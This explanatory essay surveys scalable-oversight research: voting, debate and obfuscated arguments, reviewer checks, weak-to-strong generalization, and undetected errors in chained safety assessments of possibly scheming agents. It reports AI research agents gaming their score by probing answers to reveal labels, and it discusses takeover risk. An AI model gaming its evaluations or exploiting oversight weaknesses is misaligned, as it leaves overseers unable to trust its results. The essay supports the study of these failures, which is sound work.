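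Several features of the puzzle made each step easy to check. The prompt contained a complete strategy for solving it, the current position of the disks and the previous move. That strategy allows only one correct next move, so a program could count votes by matching identical answers. The researchers also knew the correct move at every step. They didn't use this knowledge in the vote, but they used it to measure the model's error rate on a sample of steps, work out how large a lead the winning answer needed, and confirm the result at the end.

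Mistakes were also mostly independent. When the researchers ran the model twice on 10,000 randomly chosen steps, it got no step wrong both times. In the full run, however, the first two votes on a step were both wrong more often than chance would predict, and one step needed 18 rounds of voting. Replies longer than about 700 tokens (the fragments of words that a model reads and writes) were wrong about 10% of the time. The system discarded very long or badly formatted replies and asked again, which removed many of the cases where both votes were wrong.

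The experiment shows that an unreliable model can be used to complete a million dependent steps. But it resembles supervision in rounds in only some respects. The same model made every move, so no system learned from another's mistakes. The moves also didn't get harder, and the model's error rate stayed roughly constant when the researchers added disks. In a chain of overseers, each new system takes on questions that its predecessor couldn't answer. An overseer checking whether a server is under attack has no complete strategy to put in the prompt, and two good reports on the server will not match word for word.

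### Debate and the single disputed step

Voting needs most of the copies to be right, but debate can succeed if only one system finds the flaw in another's argument, as long as the judge recognises the flaw once it is pointed out. Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two copies of a system argue for different answers in front of a human judge, and developers train both to win. Researchers have since used "debate" for several different set-ups, as the later talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* points out.

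Suppose one system claims that a computer network is clean and the other that an intruder is inside it. The second system names a server, then one of its logs, and finally a line it attributes to the intruder. If the network has a million log lines and each exchange narrows the dispute to a tenth of what remained, six exchanges lead to a single line, which the judge reads to decide the debate.

Under ideal conditions, the error rate of a debate doesn't depend on the length of the argument. In the ten-part chain, a debater who knows which sub-answer is wrong points the judge to it. A judge who misjudges 1% of disputed sub-answers reaches a wrong verdict 1% of the time, whether the argument has ten parts or ten thousand. That 1% has to be the judge's error rate on the sub-answers that debaters choose to dispute, which may be much harder than average.

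Irving and his co-authors supported the idea with a result from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them. A judge with limited time who reads one argument can settle any question in the class NP, meaning questions whose "yes" answers have a short proof that is quick to check. If two perfect players debate, the same judge can settle any question in PSPACE, a class that is probably much larger. It contains every problem that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes, such as whether the first player can force a win in a complicated board game. A written proof would have to cover every possible reply, but a debate follows only one line of play.

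Their experiment was much more modest. Two programs debated which digit appeared in a handwritten image by revealing a few pixels to a judge that could not see the rest. With six pixels, the judge was right 88.9% of the time, compared with 59.4% when the pixels were chosen at random.

Later experiments used questions about short stories of 5,000 to 8,000 words. The debaters had read the story and the judge had not, but the judge could see quotations that software had verified. Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer with no opponent, and that answer is wrong half the time. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk from 2024, describes an experiment whose organisers hired half of New York University's debate team. Judges chose the right answer significantly more often after debates than after consultancies, and their confidence matched their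 accuracy better.

AI debaters produced similar results in later studies. As the debaters became better at winning, the judges became better at finding the truth. Developers would want to see this trend before relying on debate with stronger systems. With consultancy, judges became less accurate as the consultants became better at winning, but the comparison was somewhat unfair because the AI judge believed the consultant about 90% of the time. In a follow-up study, researchers trained a judge without this weakness and also trained a model to debate. Debate was again the only method under which stronger AI arguers clearly led to more accurate judgements.

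Google DeepMind found no benefit when a weaker language model judged debates on exam questions that came with no text to quote. The verified quotations may explain much of the difference, because they gave the judge some ground truth that neither debater could fake. An overseer in a late round may have no such evidence. *Empirical Progress on Debate* adds that these studies raised the judge's accuracy, whereas developers need a system that becomes more truthful when they train it on the judge's verdicts. The studies suggest that debate can reduce the errors that enter a round, but they tested one judgement at a time and did not track those errors into the next round.

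### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Debate depends on the honest side finding the mistake. In 2020 Beth Barnes and Christiano described how a dishonest debater might prevent this, and called it the obfuscated arguments problem. The dishonest debater builds a long argument for a false conclusion, with a flaw hidden somewhere in its steps. The opponent may be sure the conclusion is false but unable to say which step is wrong, and the dishonest debater may not know either.

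For example, a quick test can show that a 600-digit number is not prime, but nobody knows a quick way to find its factors. A dishonest debater can claim that the number is prime, divide the possible factors into a thousand ranges, and assert that each range contains none. At least one of these assertions is false, but an honest opponent who cannot factor the number has to guess which one to dispute. If only one is false, the opponent has a 0.1% chance of picking it. If the opponent picks wrong, the judge finds no factor in the disputed range and sides with the dishonest debater.

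In this case the opponent could show the judge the quick test. Many questions in science or security have no shortcut like this, and the opponent can only say that the argument must be wrong somewhere. If the judge accepted that reply, a dishonest debater could use it against any long argument, including a sound one. Few experiments on debate have been large or difficult enough to show how often trained systems would behave this way.

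Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a solution in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). One debater, the prover, divides a claim into smaller claims, and the other, the estimator, states how likely each of them is to be true. The prover then picks one of these probabilities and argues that it is too high or too low. The prover divides that smaller claim in turn, and the debate continues this way until it reaches a claim simple enough for a person to judge.

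The estimator does not have to find the flaw. In the example of the large number, it can give each of the thousand assertions a 99.9% probability of being true. The prover does not know which assertion is false either, so it cannot tell which estimate to challenge. A thousand independent claims, each 99.9% likely, have only about a 37% chance of all being true, so these estimates are compatible with rejecting the conclusion.

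Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proved that, under certain assumptions, an honest debater can win with roughly as much computation as the opponent uses. The most important assumption is stability, which means that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims that an argument rests on must not change the conclusion much. An argument built on many separate pieces of evidence can be stable, because the conclusion survives if a few are wrong, but an argument that fails if any one of a thousand steps fails is very unstable. The honest debater must also know how to answer the smaller claims correctly. This second requirement matters because mathematicians can rewrite almost any problem so that plenty of independent evidence bears on it, but the debater may be unable to answer the questions in the rewritten version.

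The guarantee thus covers arguments that tolerate a few mistakes. It works worst for arguments like the ten-part chain, where one wrong sub-answer spoils the whole result. Whether debate can stop errors from multiplying depends a good deal on whether developers can replace such chains with arguments from overlapping evidence. They might be able to do so when judging whether an AI system is safe to release, but usually not for a long mathematical derivation, which a proof-checking program can often check instead.

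Even a perfect solution to obfuscated arguments would leave other conditions to meet. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Hilton, Marie_DB and colleagues, 2025) lists four things that would together solve outer alignment, the problem of giving a system a training signal that rewards the right behaviour. They are debate, a solution to obfuscated arguments, good human input, and exploration guarantees, meaning that training tries enough strategies to find the ones that win.

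The theory's guarantees about systematic error are limited because they depend on good human input. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) observe in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* that human judgements define what counts as correct in the formal work on debate. A debate is in effect a shortcut through an enormous tree of questions, and at best it gives the answer people would reach if they judged every question in the tree. If people consistently misjudge certain questions, that answer can be wrong even if every debater is honest.

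### Repeated checks by one reviewer

Often a human reviewer has to decide whether to believe an AI system without a second system to argue the other side. Zhang and colleagues take the reviewer's own mistakes into account. In their scheme, an AI model makes a claim, and the reviewer asks for one detail at a time and checks it. The reviewer rejects the claim as soon as a check fails, accepts it once enough checks have passed, and rejects it if the permitted number of checks runs out first.

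A passed check counts as evidence only if the check has a known chance of exposing a false claim, whatever the AI model answers. Suppose a model claims that a conference schedule contains no conflicts. If the schedule has to meet 50 requirements and the reviewer checks one at random, a schedule with a conflict fails at least 2% of the time. That check is weak when there is only one conflict, because the reviewer would need about 150 random checks to bring the chance of missing it below 5%, and going through all 50 requirements would be quicker. Other claims have better checks. A method by the mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds tests whether two large tables of numbers were multiplied correctly, and each random test catches a wrong result at least half the time.

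More checks make it harder for a false claim to pass, but they also give a true claim more chances to fail because of a slip by the reviewer or a poor answer from the model. Suppose the reviewer carries out each of Freivalds's tests correctly 99% of the time. With five tests, a false claim passes about 3% of the time and a true claim about 95% of the time. With twenty, a false claim passes about once in a million attempts, but the reviewer rejects nearly a fifth of the true ones. Zhang and colleagues add that a tired reviewer makes more slips, so a longer review can make every check less reliable.

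They prove that the chance of ever accepting a false claim stays below a level chosen in advance, even if the AI model adapts its answers to what the reviewer has already asked. A bound like this would be very useful for supervision in rounds. If each round ended in a single verdict with at most a 0.1% chance of false acceptance, errors would add up from round to round instead of multiplying by ten each time, and the chance of any false acceptance in ten rounds would be at most 1%.

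Suitable checks are hard to find. The proof takes the power of each check and the reviewer's error rate as given, but nobody knows of a test that exposes an unsafe AI system with a known probability no matter how the system responds. The evidence from actual reviewing is also thin. Zhang and colleagues ran simulations on difficult exam questions, using a second language model in place of the reviewer. Answers that the reviewer accepted without asking for changes were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models, but not for others. When the researchers told the first model to defend wrong answers, the reviewing model rejected most of them.

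People can find small checks hard too. In 2020 experiments by Saunders and colleagues, which Zhang and colleagues discuss, each judge saw only one step of a longer argument. The judges identified some invalid arguments but disagreed widely about individual steps, and the combined verdict was unreliable. Breaking a review into pieces helps only if the pieces are easier to judge than the whole by enough to offset the larger number of judgments.

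### How researchers rated these methods in 2026

Irving has worked on debate for longer than almost anyone. He co-founded Resolution, which 80,000 Hours describes as working on the alignment of superintelligence, and is now its chief scientist. In a June 2026 interview, he told Tom Reed that he expected a "phase shift" as models become more intelligent than people. Until then, people can usually tell whether a model's work is good and correct its mistakes, but afterwards models will increasingly determine the feedback that trains their successors. Irving thought that AI companies' plans might still work then, but that nobody had a strong argument that they would.

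Two months later Irving debated Yudkowsky for 90 minutes at the ILIAD III conference. They began by stating beliefs they expected each other to reject, and showed how much they disagreed by the height of a hand. According to *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026), Yudkowsky opened by claiming that current human institutions, or any much like them, cannot align superintelligent systems. Irving signalled strong disagreement. He had said in June that the companies' plans lacked a convincing argument, so he presumably disagreed about whether people could still find one.

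Yudkowsky's claim is also broader than his 2018 objections to amplification. A proof that debate works would answer many of those objections, but it wouldn't show that a company under competitive pressure would meet the proof's conditions, or stop if it couldn't. The same limit applies to mathematical work on voting.

Christiano, who proposed reliability amplification and helped to invent debate, was cautious when he spoke as a private citizen in November 2026. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, summarises his view that no single current approach has a better than even chance of letting people control superintelligence, but that preventing models from exploiting flaws in their rewards and building better systems to grade their work should help for the next few generations of models. Christiano said it is "quite likely" that people will lose control at some point if AI progress speeds up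 rapidly on the way to superintelligence. He put the risk of an AI takeover within the next year closer to 10% than to 1%.

This is compatible with his 2016 argument, which was only that a chain can become more reliable if it starts out reliable enough and meets certain conditions. The remaining hope Patel describes is that AI systems will work out how to align their successors while progress is accelerating. People would then have to judge the solution those systems propose. It would probably be a long argument with no known correct answer to check it against, and a single hidden flaw might make it fail.

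## The case that a stronger learner corrects its supervisor's mistakes

Voting and debate are meant to remove mistakes from the supervision signal before a new system learns from it. Some mistakes may also disappear during training. When developers train a capable model on a weaker model's labels, the capable model is often more accurate than those labels, an effect called weak-to-strong generalization. The growth calculation assumes that each new system copies its overseer's mistakes exactly, so it would be too pessimistic if this effect were large and dependable.

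Experiments usually put a small model, called the weak supervisor, in the overseer's place. A larger model, called the student, learns from the weak supervisor's labels.

### Why a student can do better than its labels

Suppose a weak supervisor labels 100,000 log lines as suspicious or harmless and gets 10% wrong at random. Nothing about a line predicts whether its label is wrong, so the student cannot learn a rule that reproduces the mistakes. It could memorise them, but that takes long training and would not help it predict the labels of new lines. The rule that fits the labels best is the correct one, even though it disagrees with a tenth of them. The forum post *Weak-To-Strong Generalization* (2025) compares this to studying from a textbook full of typos. A reader who considers only grammatical sentences cannot predict the typos, so they learn roughly what they would have learned from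 a corrected edition.

The student's existing knowledge also helps. A model that can write complicated code has probably learned to tell whether code does what a user asked for. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, argued that the labels then only have to indicate which of the distinctions the student can already make is relevant. Labels that are wrong fairly often can still do that.

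A student can even start out less accurate than its supervisor. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) considers how a student with 60% accuracy could reach 75% by learning from a supervisor with 70%. The paper attributes this to complementary knowledge, meaning each model can answer some questions that the other can't.

None of this helps much with mistakes that follow a simple rule, such as labeling every line harmless if it looks like maintenance, because the student matches the labels better by learning the rule.

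### How much of the gap a student closes

The usual measure is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (student trained on correct labels − weak supervisor).

A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means it is as good as it would be if trained on correct labels. In one of their smaller experiments, Burns and colleagues used AlexNet, an image-recognition model from 2012, to supervise a much better vision model. AlexNet classified 56.6% of images correctly. The student reached 64.2% when trained on AlexNet's labels and 74.9% when trained on correct ones. Its PGR was (64.2 − 56.6) / (74.9 − 56.6), or about 0.42.

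A less capable student reached only 60.7% with AlexNet's labels, but it would have reached only 63.7% with correct labels, so its PGR was higher, at 58%. A higher PGR therefore doesn't always mean fewer mistakes. PGR also doesn't show which mistakes remain, and calculating it requires correct answers for both training and testing.

### Language tasks, chess and reward models

Burns and colleagues at OpenAI used models from the GPT-4 family for their main experiments. The largest took about ten million times as much computation in its initial training as the smallest. For each task, they trained a small model on correct answers, used it to label new examples, and trained a larger model on those labels. They also trained a copy of the larger model on correct answers to measure how well it could perform.

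| Task | Gap recovered by plain training | What helped most |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of yes-or-no language questions, on subjects such as ethics and common sense | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | A "confidence loss", which raised recovery to nearly 80% across the widest gap |
| Finding the best move in chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, over 40% when the two models were close in size | A chain of models of intermediate size |
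| Predicting which of two chatbot replies people prefer (reward modelling) | About 10%, almost never over 20% | Extra training on the replies without any preference labels, which added 10 to 20 percentage points |

Larger students recovered more of the gap on the language tasks but less of it in chess. Training on labels from very weak supervisors left some chess students worse at puzzles than the same model with no puzzle training. Students recovered least on reward modelling, which is the closest of the three tasks to supervision in rounds because a reward model supplies the signal that trains the next system.

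The confidence loss changes what training penalises. Plain training penalises the student for disagreeing with the weak label. The confidence loss divides the penalty between the weak label and the student's own current best guess:

loss = (1 − α) × disagreement with the weak label + α × disagreement with the student's own guess.

For the largest students, α rose from 0 to 0.75 over the first fifth of training, which let them keep answers they were confident about even if the labels contradicted them. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%, but it made small students slightly worse. The method also relied on knowing that about half the correct answers were "yes", which would be difficult to adapt to open-ended work. And it reinforces whatever the student is confident about, which can include its own mistakes.

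The basic effect also appears in models from other developers. The research group EleutherAI used a small Qwen model to supervise a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and found consistent gains on 21 language datasets. Most of the changes it tried to the training method didn't help, and only a version of the confidence loss showed signs of helping consistently.

### Which mistakes students copy

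Burns and colleagues measured how often students gave the same answer as their supervisors. With plain training, the rate of agreement was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy, so the two must have shared some mistakes. If a supervisor is right 70% of the time and the student agrees with it 80% of the time, they must be wrong together on at least 10% of questions, or a third of the supervisor's mistakes. Training did not necessarily cause all of these shared mistakes, since both models can give the same wrong answer to a hard question even if both learned from correct answers.

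Larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes than smaller ones did, although they had more capacity to copy them. But students much stronger than their supervisors began copying mistakes if training went on too long. Their accuracy rose, then fell before they had seen all the training examples once. On language tasks, stopping when accuracy peaked would have added about 15 percentage points to the performance gap recovered (PGR), but developers can find that peak only by checking against correct answers.

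The researchers also tested whether the type of mistake matters. They trained simple classifiers on a language model's internal representation of science questions. In one version, the supervisor used only some of the features available to the student, so the student could reproduce all of the supervisor's mistakes. The student was little more accurate than the supervisor's labels. When the researchers instead flipped the same number of correct labels at random, the student became much more accurate than the labels.

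They then combined the two kinds of error by randomly flipping some of the labels from a supervisor that the student could reproduce. The student became about as accurate as the supervisor had been before the flipping, so training had removed the random errors and kept the systematic ones.

Results on the full language tasks were similar. Burns and colleagues made several sets of labels with the same error rate but different kinds of mistake, and the PGR varied widely. When all the wrong labels were on the longest questions, students learned the mistakes much faster than those of a real weak model. The most extreme test added the weak supervisor's verdict to the text of each question, so the student could simply copy it. Plain training then recovered an average of 0.2% of the gap, compared with around 20% on the original tasks. The confidence loss recovered about 5%, compared with around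 80%.

### What has to be true for a student to correct a mistake

*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) gives conditions under which a student must do better than its labels. In its example, a crude supervisor labels a film review positive if "incredible" appears more often than "horrible", and negative if the reverse is true. It therefore mislabels a review that complains of an "incredible waste of money". But many reviews make the same complaint in other words, and some of those have the right label. A student that responds to meaning will treat all these reviews alike, so to copy the supervisor's mistake it would also have to get the correctly labelled reviews wrong.

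The argument needs two conditions. One is expansion, which means that the mislabelled examples have plenty of correctly labelled neighbours, such as paraphrases. Lang and colleagues measure it with a number *c*. If a student is right on some fraction of the correctly labelled examples, the neighbours of those examples have to include at least *c* times that fraction of the mislabelled ones. The other condition is robustness, which means that the student gives most examples the same answer as most of their neighbours. For a perfectly robust student that fits the labels reasonably well, the theory gives the limit

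student's error rate ≤ *d* + α(1 − 3*c*/2),

where α is now the error rate of the labels and *d* is how often the student disagrees with them. A perfect copy of the labels would have *d* = 0 and an error rate of α, which is above the limit whenever *c* is greater than zero. A robust student therefore cannot copy the labels exactly.

Tests on real film reviews show that correction depends heavily on expansion. The word-counting rule mislabelled 11% of the negative reviews it covered, and the student mislabelled at most 4% of them in any of five training runs. Among positive reviews, the rule mislabelled 33% and the student's worst error rate was 35%, so the student made no net correction, a failure that an average over the two classes would have hidden. The measured value of *c* was 0.85 for negative reviews but only 0.50 for positive ones.

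*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (2024) builds on this theory and emphasises examples that contain both an easy pattern and a hard one. Suppose some log lines contain a known malicious address and a subtle irregularity in timing. The supervisor recognises the address and labels those lines correctly. The student can learn from these labels that the timing is also suspicious, and then recognise intrusions that have no known malicious address. If the two patterns never appear together, the student can't learn the timing pattern from the weak labels in this way.

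For simpler learners, mathematicians can calculate exactly how much of a supervisor's error a student inherits. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, study students that fit a linear model to the supervisor's labels. In the main case, the student's error is the part of the right answer that it cannot represent plus the part of the supervisor's error that it can. In their example, two groups of supervisors have the same average error of 5, but the student's error is 3 with one group and 6 with the other because the groups are wrong in different directions.

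This result means that a stronger student will not necessarily correct more of its supervisor's mistakes. A student that can represent more things loses less of the right answer but can also inherit more of its supervisor's error, and either effect may be larger. Li and Cai also proved that it is impossible to tell which is larger from unlabelled data alone. They constructed two situations in which the supervisors' labels and the students' predictions are the same in both. Learning from one of the supervisors reduces the error by 3 in the first situation and increases it by 1 in the second. Telling the situations apart requires some correct labels, though possibly not many.

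Other theories rely on how the student trains. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists the advantages that earlier work gave the student over its supervisor, such as greater capacity, stronger limits on how closely it fits the data, or training that stops early. Moniri and Hassani (2025) proved in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that, for one simple type of model, a student with stronger limits can compensate for a supervisor that fitted its own data too closely.

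Outside such conditions, the effect can disappear or reverse. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) proves that, in its model of the problem, training on biased labels doesn't converge on the right answer. In its experiments, GPT-3.5 Turbo gained no mathematical ability from weaker models. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) compared training on maths solutions that included written reasoning with training on final answers alone. On a set of school-level problems, student models scored 75.2% with the reasoning. Without it they scored 13.6%, which was lower than their weak teachers' scores.

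### Chains of stronger and stronger students

Most of these experiments have only one round. Burns and colleagues also tested a chain on the chess puzzles. The smallest model labelled puzzles for a slightly larger one, which labelled new puzzles for a third, which did the same for the final student. When a small model supervised a much larger one directly, the student's accuracy levelled off as the gap grew, but with the chain it kept rising. The chain helped only a little on language tasks and not at all in reward modelling. Smaller steps helped in chess because students there had recovered much less of a wide gap than of a narrow one, which was not true of the other tasks.

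Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, ran a longer chain on chess puzzles, from a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters to one with 14 billion. They also filtered the supervisor's labels in each round. A small neural network used the supervisor's internal activity to estimate whether each label was correct, and they trained only on the labels it rated most likely to be correct. The first supervisor solved 6.9% of test puzzles, but about 95% of the labels that passed the filter were correct.

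| How the student trained | 4-billion model | 8-billion model | 14-billion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest model's labels, unfiltered | 27.0% | 33.7% | 38.1% |
| Chain, unfiltered | 30.1% | 34.2% | 39.1% |
| Smallest model's labels, filtered | 35.4% | 38.0% | 44.1% |
| Chain, filtered | 36.9% | 40.1% | 48.2% |
| Correct answers | 36.2% | 37.0% | 40.0% |

The gains held through every round. With filtering, the chain's advantage over direct supervision grew from 1.5 percentage points to 4.1. Without filtering, it fell from 3.1 points to about 1.

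The 14-billion model did better than a copy trained on correct answers, mainly because the filter chose better examples to learn from. When Uzunoğlu and colleagues kept the smallest model's filtered puzzles but replaced the few wrong labels with official solutions, the 14-billion model's score hardly changed. A chess program rated some of the "wrong" moves stronger than the official ones.

This is good evidence that errors don't have to build up when a model supervises its successor. But the researchers trained the filter on puzzles with known solutions, so the chain had some access to correct answers. The filter also worked less well when they applied it to a different kind of task. And the puzzles came from the same collection in every round, whereas a chain of overseers has to move on to harder work.

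Starting accuracy matters more when the problems get harder each round. Shin and colleagues found this in models trained on their own answers, a related setting without a stronger student. In a task whose problems grew from one room to thirteen, a model that began with 99.4% accuracy on single rooms averaged 80.9% on the larger problems, while one that began with 79.9% averaged 19.4%.

In the ten-part chain, training has to remove about 90% of label errors in every round to keep the error rate from rising above its initial 1%. This assumes that the students would make no mistakes if they learned from correct labels, so that the PGR is the share of label errors that training removes. With a PGR of 80%, the error rate rises to 1.9%, 3.5% and 6% over three rounds and eventually levels off at around 17%. With a PGR of 50%, it rises to 4.8%, 19% and 44% over the same three rounds.

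Those figures are based on the assumption that training removes every kind of error equally well, but the experiments with flipped labels suggest that it mostly removes random ones. Voting among copies also mostly removes random errors, so a chain that uses both methods may gain less than their separate results suggest. The first method leaves fewer random errors for the second to remove, and neither does much to correct a mistake that every copy makes.

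### AI agents that search for better methods

AI agents have also found ways to raise the PGR. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to nine agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agents proposed methods, ran experiments and shared their findings. The weak supervisor was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, the student had 4 billion, and the task was to predict which of two chat replies people would prefer. Two of the researchers had first spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, for about $18,000.

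This was a large improvement, because chat preferences are similar to the reward-modelling task on which Burns and colleagues had recovered so little. Several of the agents' methods relied heavily on the student's own judgement. One, with a PGR of 0.93, searched the student's internal activity, without using labels, for a pattern that might mark the better reply. It gave more weight to weak labels that agreed with this pattern, then adjusted the student so that swapping the order of the two replies didn't change its preference. Another, with a PGR of 0.78, estimated how likely the weak supervisor was to be wrong on each example and combined that estimate with the student's initial prediction.

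Such methods work only if the student's initial predictions are informative. Wen and colleagues applied two of the methods to new datasets without changing their design. The best one worked on both mathematics and code. The other worked on mathematics but failed on code, where the untrained student's predictions were much weaker. They also took the method that had reached a PGR of 0.78 and tried it on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. It improved the result by half a point, which was within the noise. They suspected that they hadn't drawn out the model's knowledge well enough, since they had tried only one simple way of eliciting its preference.

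The agents never received the correct labels, but they could submit predictions as often as they liked and see the PGR each time. They used this to cheat in ways the researchers had not predicted. They tried many random starting points and used the best-scoring model to train the next one. They also changed single answers to see whether the score rose, which revealed the correct label. On the coding task, some agents ran the programs to see which worked, so they needed neither the supervisor nor the student. The best method's transfer to new datasets is evidence that it was more than a trick of this kind. Still, the search depended on an accurate score, and nobody can provide one for work that people cannot judge.

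### Whether the results apply to superhuman systems

Burns and colleagues trained their weak supervisors on correct answers, so the supervisors were wrong mainly because they lacked ability, but people who supervise a superhuman system may also be biased or misled. The researchers also checked results against correct answers many times while developing their methods, although they set aside the full GPT-4 model and about half the language tasks until the end.

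Another difficulty is that the students had probably seen similar questions during their initial training on human text, so weak labels only had to bring out answers they had already learned. Knowledge beyond what people have written down may be harder to draw out this way. The experiment with AlexNet partly answers this objection, because its students had learned from images without any labels and still recovered 42% and 58% of the gap. The forum post *Weak-To-Strong Generalization* adds that if the desired behaviour has to be present in the training data, weak labels can draw out roughly the best human performance but not much more. It is less clear whether that limit applies to models that gain abilities in other ways, such as by trial and error.

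The most serious objection is that students may find it easier to imitate people's mistakes than small models' mistakes. The large models in these experiments were surprisingly bad at copying small models' mistakes, perhaps because they had never had a reason to learn how small models go wrong. But models trained on human writing have had a lot of practice at predicting people. If a student can predict that a reviewer will miss a certain kind of fault, it can learn to give the reviewer's verdict instead of the correct one. In the test that included the supervisor's verdict in the question, imitation was that easy, and the benefit almost vanished.

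According to the forum post, students should learn such imitation once they are strong enough. The post compares them to programs that run old video games on modern computers. Reproducing an old console exactly takes a much more powerful machine than the original, so a student that is only moderately stronger may be unable to imitate its supervisor. In Burns and colleagues' experiments, however, larger students agreed less with their supervisors' mistakes across a very wide range of sizes. The supervisors were small models, so the trend may not hold for human mistakes. Burns and colleagues suggested testing this by having people with the knowledge of eight-year-olds supervise the strongest models.

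Part of the difficulty is that plain training has the wrong target. *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026) points out that most methods still train the student to match outputs defined by the weak teacher, so a student that matched them perfectly would only reproduce the teacher or something derived from it. The paper instead compares the weak model before and after its own training, and uses the direction of the change to adjust how strongly the student learns from its own attempts. The forum post proposes limiting the total influence of weak labels, however many there are. Its author thought this would address imitation but was no more hopeful about superhuman performance.

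Finally, most of these experiments measured accuracy on a fixed set of questions. Burns and colleagues trained reward models but did not train another system to earn high scores from them, so they left open whether a reward model that recovers most of the gap would stay accurate during such training. In supervision by rounds, the next system would be trained to earn high scores from the student, including scores that result from mistakes the student had failed to correct.

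## The case that errors no one detects are the main danger

Voting and debate depend on someone in the process recognising a mistake, and a stronger student mostly corrects mistakes that follow no pattern. None of these methods catches systematic errors that nobody recognises. Bowkis and colleagues argue that such errors could lead developers to release a dangerous AI system because a safety assessment convinced everyone involved.

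### How a convincing assessment can be wrong

The chain of safety assessments starts with an Agent 0 that is not scheming, meaning that it is not strategically pursuing a hidden aim. At each step, Agent N and a team of people estimate the probability that Agent N+1 is not scheming either. The hope is that each step is small enough for one agent to help work out how to make the next one safe. The team also has to consider the round after that. If Agent N+1 will do safety research, they need to know whether people can check that research well enough to rely on it.

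The weak point is what Bowkis and colleagues call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem or writing code for an experiment, has clear criteria for success, and experts agree on whether a result meets them. A fuzzy task lacks such criteria but can still be easy to judge. For example, people recognise a bus in a photograph even if they can't say exactly how. A fuzzy task is hard to supervise when people's judgement of the result is systematically flawed.

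Safety research contains many such tasks because nobody can measure safety directly without putting an agent in a position to do serious harm. Researchers rely instead on substitutes, such as honesty tests, probes of a model's internal activity and experiments on weaker models, and someone has to judge how far each result applies to the agent itself. Routine work involves similar judgements. For example, an agent that tests a model for bad behaviour has to choose which behaviours to look for, build a realistic situation and interpret what the model did.

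The errors that get through review are mostly of kinds that reviewers find hard to detect. Suppose a batch of research contains 100 errors, half of them obvious and half subtle, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious ones and 10% of the subtle ones. They catch 50 errors and miss 50, of which 45 are subtle. If the agents learn from the corrections and repeat only the errors that got through, reviewers will catch just 9 of the 50 errors in the next batch. The reviewers are as good as before, but their detection rate has dropped from 50% to 18%, and finding 9 errors instead of 50 looks like progress to them.

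Human researchers also want their reviewers' approval, but Bowkis and colleagues think training pushes AI research much harder toward whatever reviewers will approve. AI agents can make mistakes that reviewers don't think to look for. A person writing a test for scheming probably wouldn't name the file "scheming_test.py" if the model being tested could see the name, but an agent might. Agents also produce more research than people can review carefully, and some of their arguments may become too unfamiliar for people to follow.

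Other sciences recover from errors of judgement. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a medium called the luminiferous aether, until an experiment by Michelson and Morley in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905 forced them to give up the idea. Bowkis and colleagues argue that safety research can't count on recovering in this way, because developers may release a dangerous agent before anybody finds the mistake. Many mistakes about safety would probably have milder consequences first, giving people a chance to notice them. The argument is therefore strongest for agents that behave well until they can do serious harm.

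Errors in a measure that other researchers use spread furthest. Suppose Agent N designs an honesty test that counts how often a model contradicts itself. A model that tells the same lie every time gets a perfect score. A single study that relies on the test will reach one wrong conclusion, but if the test becomes the standard measure, later agents will develop training methods that raise the score, and some of those methods will make models lie more consistently. People still design most such measures, but Bowkis and colleagues expect agents to take over this work too, and expect the flaws in the agents' measures to be harder to spot.

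Bowkis and colleagues describe what could happen but don't estimate how often it would. They also discuss assessments that go wrong even though each study is right, because researchers treat related evidence as independent. For errors in individual studies, much depends on whether training favours the mistakes that overseers miss, which researchers can test.

### Why a 1% error rate can be harmless or disastrous

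Christiano argued in 2016 that an overseer who fails 1% of the time shifts a reward by only about 0.01, which is a reason to doubt that undetected errors are the main danger. In his model, the overseer fails at random, regardless of the action. He treated inputs that almost always cause a failure as a separate problem, which he called security amplification.

Chance failures do little harm because they leave the order of rewards unchanged. Suppose a correct answer should earn 1 and a wrong answer 0. Let *f* be the chance that the overseer approves a wrong answer and *m* the chance that the overseer rejects a correct one. Correct answers then earn 1 − *m* on average and wrong ones earn *f*, so the difference between them is

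J = 1 − *f* − *m*.

If the overseer flips 1% of verdicts at random, J is 0.98. If it flips 40%, J is only 0.2, because correct answers earn 0.6 on average and wrong ones earn 0.4. That difference is much smaller than it should be, but a more accurate system still earns more.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out the consequences for a common form of reinforcement learning. The system gives several answers to the same question, and training makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely. If *w* is the share of answers that are wrong, it changes over time at the rate

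d*w*/d*t* = −η(J/σ)*w*²(1 − *w*)²,

where η is the learning rate and σ measures how much the rewards vary. Everything except J is positive, so wrong answers die out if J is above zero and take over if J is below zero. Random errors slow learning down without changing where it ends. The prediction about the sign of J held when Rad and colleagues trained a small Qwen model to write Python programs.

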